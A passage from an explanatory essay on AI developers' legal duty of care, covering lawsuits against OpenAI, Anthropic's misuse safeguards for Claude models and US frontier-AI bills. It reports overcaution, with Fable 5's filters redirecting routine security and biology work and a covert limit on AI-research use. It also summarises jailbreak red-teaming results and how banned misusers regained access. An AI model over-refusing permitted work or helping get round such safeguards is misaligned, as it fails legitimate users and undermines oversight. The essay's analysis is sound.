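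American law generally allows but does not require a company to disclose a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but would not report users who seemed likely to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. In May 2026 it introduced a less intrusive option for adults at risk of suicide, which lets them choose a friend or relative whom the company may alert. This wouldn't work for someone planning an attack, who has no reason to choose a contact.

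### Suits by states and nonprofits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

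These suits mainly assert a duty not to mislead consumers. This duty is narrower than a duty of care, because a company could satisfy it by describing a dangerous product honestly, but it is often easier to enforce. A state can usually win a deceptive-advertising case without proving that the product caused a particular death, so it avoids the arguments about uplift and superseding causes that make Joshi's case difficult. The risk is that developers will respond by saying less about safety instead of doing more to improve it.

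Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Its ten claims include negligence, design defect, and deceptive and unfair practices, so Florida is asserting a duty of care as well as a duty to be truthful. The state also opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime is a principal in it, and James Uthmeier, the attorney general, said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". The hard part of such a prosecution is that ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would ordinarily have to show that OpenAI or someone who works there had the state of mind the crime requires.

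In November 2026 nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, filed a far broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

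California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight a practice that threatens its mission. This may help the nonprofits, but they must still persuade a judge that developing a frontier model is unfair in itself, and that a court should stop an industry that legislatures have so far chosen to regulate.

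The nonprofits claim there is a duty not to build the models at all, which no filter or monitoring team would satisfy. Under the Hand formula, the burden of not building them includes all the good they would have done. A halt could still be justified if the danger were large enough and lesser precautions could not reduce it, and some company leaders' warnings suggest that they take the possibility of such a large danger seriously. But a judge would have to weigh a possible catastrophe against future benefits, with much less evidence than a jury would have about Dobbs's broken leg.

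## Safeguards against weapons and hacking misuse

The case for halting frontier development and the case for a duty of care both depend partly on whether precautions short of a halt work. To keep people from getting help with weapons or hacking, developers mainly test models before release, train them to refuse, screen requests and answers, monitor accounts, check identities, and give the most capable models to a few trusted users first. Much of the published evidence on these measures comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

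### Testing and refusal training

Developers test a model before release to learn how it could help someone cause harm. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It also ran an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

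Testing shows the developer which safeguards are needed, though it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. It also makes later harm easier to foresee, as it did in Dobbs's case. A duty of care therefore has to include testing, or it would reward developers for not testing.

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each conversation, because the model itself does the refusing. Refusal training works much better against people who ask plainly than against people who have prepared ways to get around it. In one Anthropic test, a Claude model with no other safeguard refused only 14 percent of requests designed to get around its training.

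### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. The filter missing in Dobbs's case could be a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a pair of them to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Under the chemical-weapons version, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers then used a model that had not been trained to refuse requests to generate many requests and answers of both kinds, and trained the classifiers on them.

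One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its safeguards and offered them up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round them for almost every question in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more harmless requests than later ones did.

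In an automated test, a more lenient version cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86 percent without classifiers to under 5 percent. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The 3,000 hours of human testing did not include this version. When Anthropic opened a similar system to a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels.

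*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that is more precise and needs much less computing. The first step towards it was to replace the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 requests and two in the new one over 226,000. That is about half the rate, although two weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison. At this stage, the new design needed 50 percent more computing than the old one.

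The researchers then reduced the computing needed by having a lightweight classifier screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In the final system, the first classifier is a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while it writes, so it needs hardly any extra computing.

This system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation the single classifier needed. At that rate, it would interrupt about 500 in a million ordinary requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals under the 2025 system. In over 1,700 hours of trying, attackers found no method that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert attackers had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though only with substantial effort.

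The saving matters for a duty of care because the burden of a precaution is part of the Hand formula. If the old pair of classifiers still added 23.7 percent to computing costs, the final system would add about 0.9 percent. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay about $9 million for classifiers instead of $237 million. It might reasonably have called the precaution too expensive in early 2025, but that would be a poor excuse a year later.

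Classifiers can also limit how much help a person gets without stopping them entirely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in a country where the company does not offer Claude, who exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it with two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical.

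### Monitoring accounts

A developer also needs to notice people who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Someone who makes 14 attempts has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 14 percent, provided the person does not open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

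Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations, so detecting it requires keeping records. Since June 2026, Anthropic's policy for its most capable models has been to keep business customers' traffic for 30 days. Some of those customers previously had their traffic deleted immediately, so they lose some privacy under this policy. Anthropic later developed a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers, and it exempted eligible customers from retention until the system was ready.

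Monitoring can catch misuse late, as it did in the spring of 2026, when a lone French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The hacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform and set up dark-web services where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic eventually traced the operation in detail and disrupted it, but by then it had run for a month on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and the hacker had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets.

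A developer may need days to stop an attack after noticing it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banning accounts as it found them, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had attacked about thirty organisations and breached a few.

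A month's delay does not prove negligence. A court would ask when the first warning signs appeared and whether a reasonable developer would have acted on them sooner. Still, monitoring protects later victims much better than the first ones, and banning the hacker does not undo the harm to people whose political opinions are already on the dark web.

Banned users may regain access. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, after a classifier had blocked a request about altering the chikungunya virus. The operator regained access within days. The service also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Safeguards work better if every developer adopts them.

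### Checking who is asking

Some requests are useful or dangerous depending on who makes them, and their wording does not show which. Anthropic found researchers in state-supported programmes using Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Its classifiers mostly allowed this because they were designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

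In such a programme, the developer checks a person's identity, employer and purpose before relaxing a safeguard. Anthropic has one for defensive security work and one for the life sciences. The checks are similar to a pharmacist asking for a prescription before handing over opiates. They also take time, require applicants to disclose information about their work, and favour people at established institutions over independent researchers. That burden is much easier to justify for help with dangerous viruses than for help with homework.

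### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Staged access means giving a model to a few users before, or instead of, releasing it widely. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Willison noted that the model had found serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Anthropic did not offer the model to the public.

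Instead, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix its weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners in this effort, *Project Glasswing*, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws protects people only once they are fixed, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Staged access therefore gives defenders extra time to prepare but does not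 provide lasting protection.

In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly ask what had changed in a week. Part of the answer may be that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but settled for strong ones that also blocked many harmless requests.

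When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned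 on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon result was minor because several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In a negligence case, this would be the same uplift argument that OpenAI makes about the Florida State University shooting. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time.

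Later results are encouraging but limited. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which it released in September. It also found no hacking operations that used a Fable or Mythos model when it reviewed misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period, and hackers could still use older Claude models with weaker safeguards.

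### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocked even more routine coding requests.

Much of the legitimate work that these safeguards disrupt is done by defenders. A hospital may hire a security firm to break into its network and find its weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. The firm needs much the same code as a criminal would. Fable 5.1 will look for software flaws, but the system still sends requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to a weaker model. Anthropic expects the changes in Fable 5.1 to cut interventions by its hacking safeguards by about 60 percent per session in its coding tool. It still tells users of its Fable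 models, including the newer Fable 5.2, to expect routine security work to be redirected often.

Biologists lost more access, because at launch Fable 5 redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including requests for help with a lab result. An update in August cut these redirections by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

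Verified users can get more access, but at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. A security team at a Kenyan hospital would have had to use a weaker model, and criminals would not necessarily have been worse off.

Redirecting a request to another model is less of a burden on users than refusing it, because they still get an answer, even if it is not as good. It also matters that users know about the redirection, because they can then look for help elsewhere and might otherwise rely on a worse answer without realizing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew within about a day after researchers and developers objected.

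The burden of a safeguard depends heavily on its subject. The 2026 classifiers for weapons questions flagged one request in 2,000, while Fable 5's safeguards, which cover far more subjects, affected up to one session in 20. A session can contain many requests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still large. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent's ingredients, whereas thousands of programmers look for security flaws every day. A court could reasonably demand a strict filter for questions about nerve agents and a more lenient one for questions about security flaws.

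### Models that anyone can download

Most of these precautions work only because the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model never sees users' requests. If it later finds a dangerous weakness, it can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

| Precaution | Developer runs the model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Possible, and can continue afterwards | Possible, but cannot lead to a recall |
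| Refusal training | Stays in place | Users can remove it |
| Classifiers | Cover every request | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible | Impossible |
| Identity checks | Possible at any time | Possible only before download |
| Staged access | Developer can widen or withdraw it | Irreversible once the weights are public |

OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could. They trained it further on biology tasks and hacking exercises to see what a skilled wrongdoer might turn it into.

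Even after this training, the model performed worse in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released and judged to be below its "High" level of danger. It did only slightly better in biology than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI relied partly on these results when it decided to publish the weights.

This was a sensible test because it measured what the model could be modified to do, not just how it behaved at release. But it covered only what was possible with the methods of 2025. Later training methods or better tools may get more out of the same parameters, which OpenAI cannot take back. Comparing new models with existing ones also has a weakness, because ten releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass and still add up to a large increase in danger.

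Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did about as well on unrelated ones.

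The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. Open-weight models need this kind of safeguard because it remains in the copies that people download.

The study's results may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and may be able to infer the missing facts from the rest of their training data. And a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it. Filtering will probably help less against hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with software, and a developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model bad at programming.

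### The decision to release

For an open-weight model, the duty of care applies almost entirely to what the developer does before it publishes the weights. Suppose a weakness causes $1 million of harm a month and the developer discovers it after two months. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the weakness at once, the total harm is $2 million. If people keep using downloaded copies for three years, the total is $36 million. The developer of an open model should therefore test more thoroughly and leave a wider margin for error. If its tests show serious uplift that it cannot remove, reasonable care may mean keeping the weights private.

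That decision also has drawbacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open release spreads power over AI more widely, encourages competition and innovation, and lets outside scientists examine models directly. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A security firm can use one for work that a hosted model would refuse. Users also keep access to an open model if the developer or a government changes its mind, whereas everyone who depended on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks in June 2026.

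Kapoor and colleagues also argue that critics should measure the added risk of an open model against what people can already do with closed models and the internet. This is the uplift test again, and it supports releasing most open models because they add little to what a wrongdoer can already do. It gives much less support to publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to offer the public even on its own servers. A developer that is unsure could first host the model for several months, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring.

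## The duty in American bills and laws

At the end of August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047), which would have imposed a statutory duty of care on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California and New York have since enacted narrower laws, and several proposals in Congress would revive parts of SB 1047.

### What SB 1047 required

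The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to some expensive modified versions of them. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm".

Critical harms were disasters, such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and if a model had carried it out or given precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model acting with little human oversight caused it by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably severe harms counted too. Pruitt's attack on Dobbs would have been far too small to count as a critical harm.

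Before training, the developer had to write a safety plan that described its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to be able to stop training and shut down every copy of the model under its control, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. Before release, it had to test whether the model could help cause a critical harm and add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

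Under the bill, only the state's attorney general could seek penalties or damages from a developer. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it preserved their existing claims, so someone like Dobbs could still have sued for negligence.

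### Liability for all misuse?

The most important condition for liability under SB 1047 was that the developer must first have violated the bill. One charge against the bill was that it made developers liable for whatever anyone did with their models, and some press reports could have given that impression. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. That description omits the requirement of a violation.

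Suppose terrorists get round a model's safeguards and use its help to make a nerve agent that kills hundreds of people. If the developer had tested the model properly, added safeguards that matched the danger and followed its plan, the state would have had no violation to sue over under the bill. Under full liability, the developer would have had to pay damages for all the deaths. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the uplift test.

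*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, likewise explains that the attorney general could fine a developer only if it failed to take reasonable care and harm followed. The final text was a little harsher, because an imminent threat to public safety could take the place of actual harm.

The critics had a better point about the ban on risky releases, which did not mention care. A developer that had tested its model diligently and honestly thought it safe might still have broken the ban if a court later judged the risk unreasonable. The original developer also remained responsible for versions that others had modified cheaply. These rules were demanding, but they applied only if the risk was unreasonable, so they fell well short of making developers liable for all misuse.

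Legislators replaced an earlier draft's "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The earlier, stricter wording could have required a developer to vouch for the model's safety, not just to act with reasonable care.

### The opponents' case and the veto

The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill and called it an innovation killer (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Andrew Ng's objection to regulating general-purpose models was part of this campaign, but opponents could make a better argument from uncertainty.

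A developer had to write its safety plan before training, when it could not know what the model would be able to do. Nobody had settled which tests were good enough, yet a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year. The uncertainty was greatest for open-weight models, because the plan had to address what other people might turn the model into. A cautious developer might have stopped publishing weights, which would have hurt everyone who relies on open models. This objection is weaker for a model that the developer hosts and can still correct after release.

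Newsom gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not object to the standard of reasonable care.

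The point about small models supports covering more developers, not exempting the largest. The point about settings makes sense for medical software or hiring tools, but it makes less sense for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask an ordinary chatbot.

### California's SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Like the vetoed bill, it covers models based on their size, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, although Newsom had criticised that approach. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

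Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside testers. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no general minimum standard for those safeguards. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

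SB 1047 would have required developers to act reasonably, whereas SB 53 requires them to do what they have promised. Suppose one company promises to test its model for weapons risks every month but does so only every two months, while another promises one test a year and carries it out. Only the first company has broken the law, although it tests six times as often. This gives developers a reason to promise less. The requirement to publish these promises partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and employees can see a weak promise, and a victim's lawyer could compare it with rivals' promises.

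SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some misuse. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If Pruitt had used a chatbot's code to black out a city, directing each step himself, the damage might have been a critical harm under SB 1047 but would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

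Only the attorney general can enforce the framework rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in late amendments, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A $1 million penalty is small for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, which could save more than that by skipping one large round of tests.

### New York's RAISE Act

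New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change the bill, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

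The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the RAISE Act's original text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amendments also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

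The amended act is still somewhat tougher than California's. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", report serious incidents within 72 hours, and register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements. The act creates no right for private people to sue. It preserves a developer's ability to argue that somebody else, such as Pruitt, was responsible for a harm, but it does not require a court to accept that argument.

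| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer act reasonably? | Yes | No | No |
| Must it publish a safety plan and follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which developers have the main duties? | Any with a model over 10²⁶ calculations and $100m of computing | Any with a model over 10²⁶ calculations and revenue over $500m | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |
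| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the New York amendments, soon tried to restore a minimum standard. In May he introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which would direct the new office to set standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", so a developer could no longer comply simply by following a weak framework.

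### The Senate's duty-of-care talks

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were considering a federal duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

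A second report, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added three days later that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

This would be a prior duty, and it would reverse the burden of proof in a negligence suit by making the developer show that it was careful. But if the law left "reasonable" undefined, a secretary could demand much more from a company the administration disliked than from one it favoured. The right to go to court would limit that power, though a company that won months later would still have lost those months.

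The talks involved John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the negotiations. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, because he thought existing powers were adequate.

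### The FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026, and its text is published. Safety groups had attacked their June draft because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one critic calling this a "generational mistake".

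The July bill goes further than SB 53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Developers' frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements written by a new Commerce Department official. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons if that help is not publicly available, which would narrow the gap in SB 53.

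Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That test is easier to pass than the Hand formula. A model that brings $5 billion of benefits a year and carries $100 million a year of expected catastrophic harm would pass it. But if a monitoring team costing $40 million would prevent $60 million of that harm, as in the earlier example, the Hand formula would require the developer to hire the team, while a verifier who asked only whether the benefits outweighed the risk would not. The Commerce Department could close this gap by requiring such precautions in its rules for frameworks.

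If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend it, initially for up to 45 days. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. It preserved generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law.

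Trahan published a revised version in November. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it no longer overrides stronger state laws but contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so it has lost its main Republican sponsor. The original bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

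The SAFE AI Act would impose stricter requirements. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had released a discussion draft by 4 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

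The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This seems aimed at models that go wrong by themselves, so it might not help Dobbs, because the model did what his attacker asked. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, and developers may have replaced their models several times by then.

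Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

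None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. They did not include the Senate negotiators' plan or the October House draft. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### What counts as reasonable

A duty of reasonable care does not tell a developer how many weeks to test a model or how many harmful answers a filter may miss. Hochul raised this vagueness objection against the first RAISE Act. If developers have to guess, some will block far more harmless requests than they need to or spend money on precautions that do little. Officials may also treat similar companies differently.

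Negligence law is already vague in this way, and carmakers have worked under it since *Larsen*. But a court in a negligence case can look back at one injury and ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented it. A regulator judging before release whether a developer is careful enough has no injury to narrow the question. The objection is therefore stronger against a prior duty than against a lawsuit like Dobbs's.

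A legislature could list the required precautions instead, but the list would soon be out of date, as the falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers suggests. SB 1047 took a middle course. It would have required courts to consider four factors, none decisive alone: the quality of a developer's safety plan, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

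Standards bodies could supply more detail on what the duty requires. Choi explains that following a good technical standard would be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof. He sees some grounds for optimism because there are few commercial developers and they use similar methods. But he also notes that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have produced little agreement. The main American framework for AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". Standards will probably come sooner for narrow dangers, such as help with known chemical weapons, than for the safety of a model as a whole.

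Auditors can tell a developer that its precautions are inadequate before anyone gets hurt. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but needs a standard to judge whether those tests were enough. Developers would also choose and pay their auditors, who might hesitate to fail a large client. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this problem by licensing verifiers and having Congress's watchdog report every year on their independence.

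Developers can also look to industry custom, since they can see what their rivals do. Courts generally judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession, and Choi thinks a similar rule might suit AI developers while experts still disagree about the best methods. Under such a rule, a developer could follow a respectable minority approach without being negligent.

In most other fields, following custom is only evidence of reasonable care. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains had missed forecasts that sent other tugs into shelter. Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though tugs commonly went without receivers. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote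 that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Industry custom is an especially weak guide for frontier AI, because a handful of competing companies set it and each can save money if all skip a precaution. Under Hand's ruling, a developer also cannot be sure it has done enough by copying its rivals. A legislature could give developers that certainty by making compliance with an approved standard a complete defence, but victims would then bear the loss whenever the standard fell behind the technology.

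## The duty in European Union law

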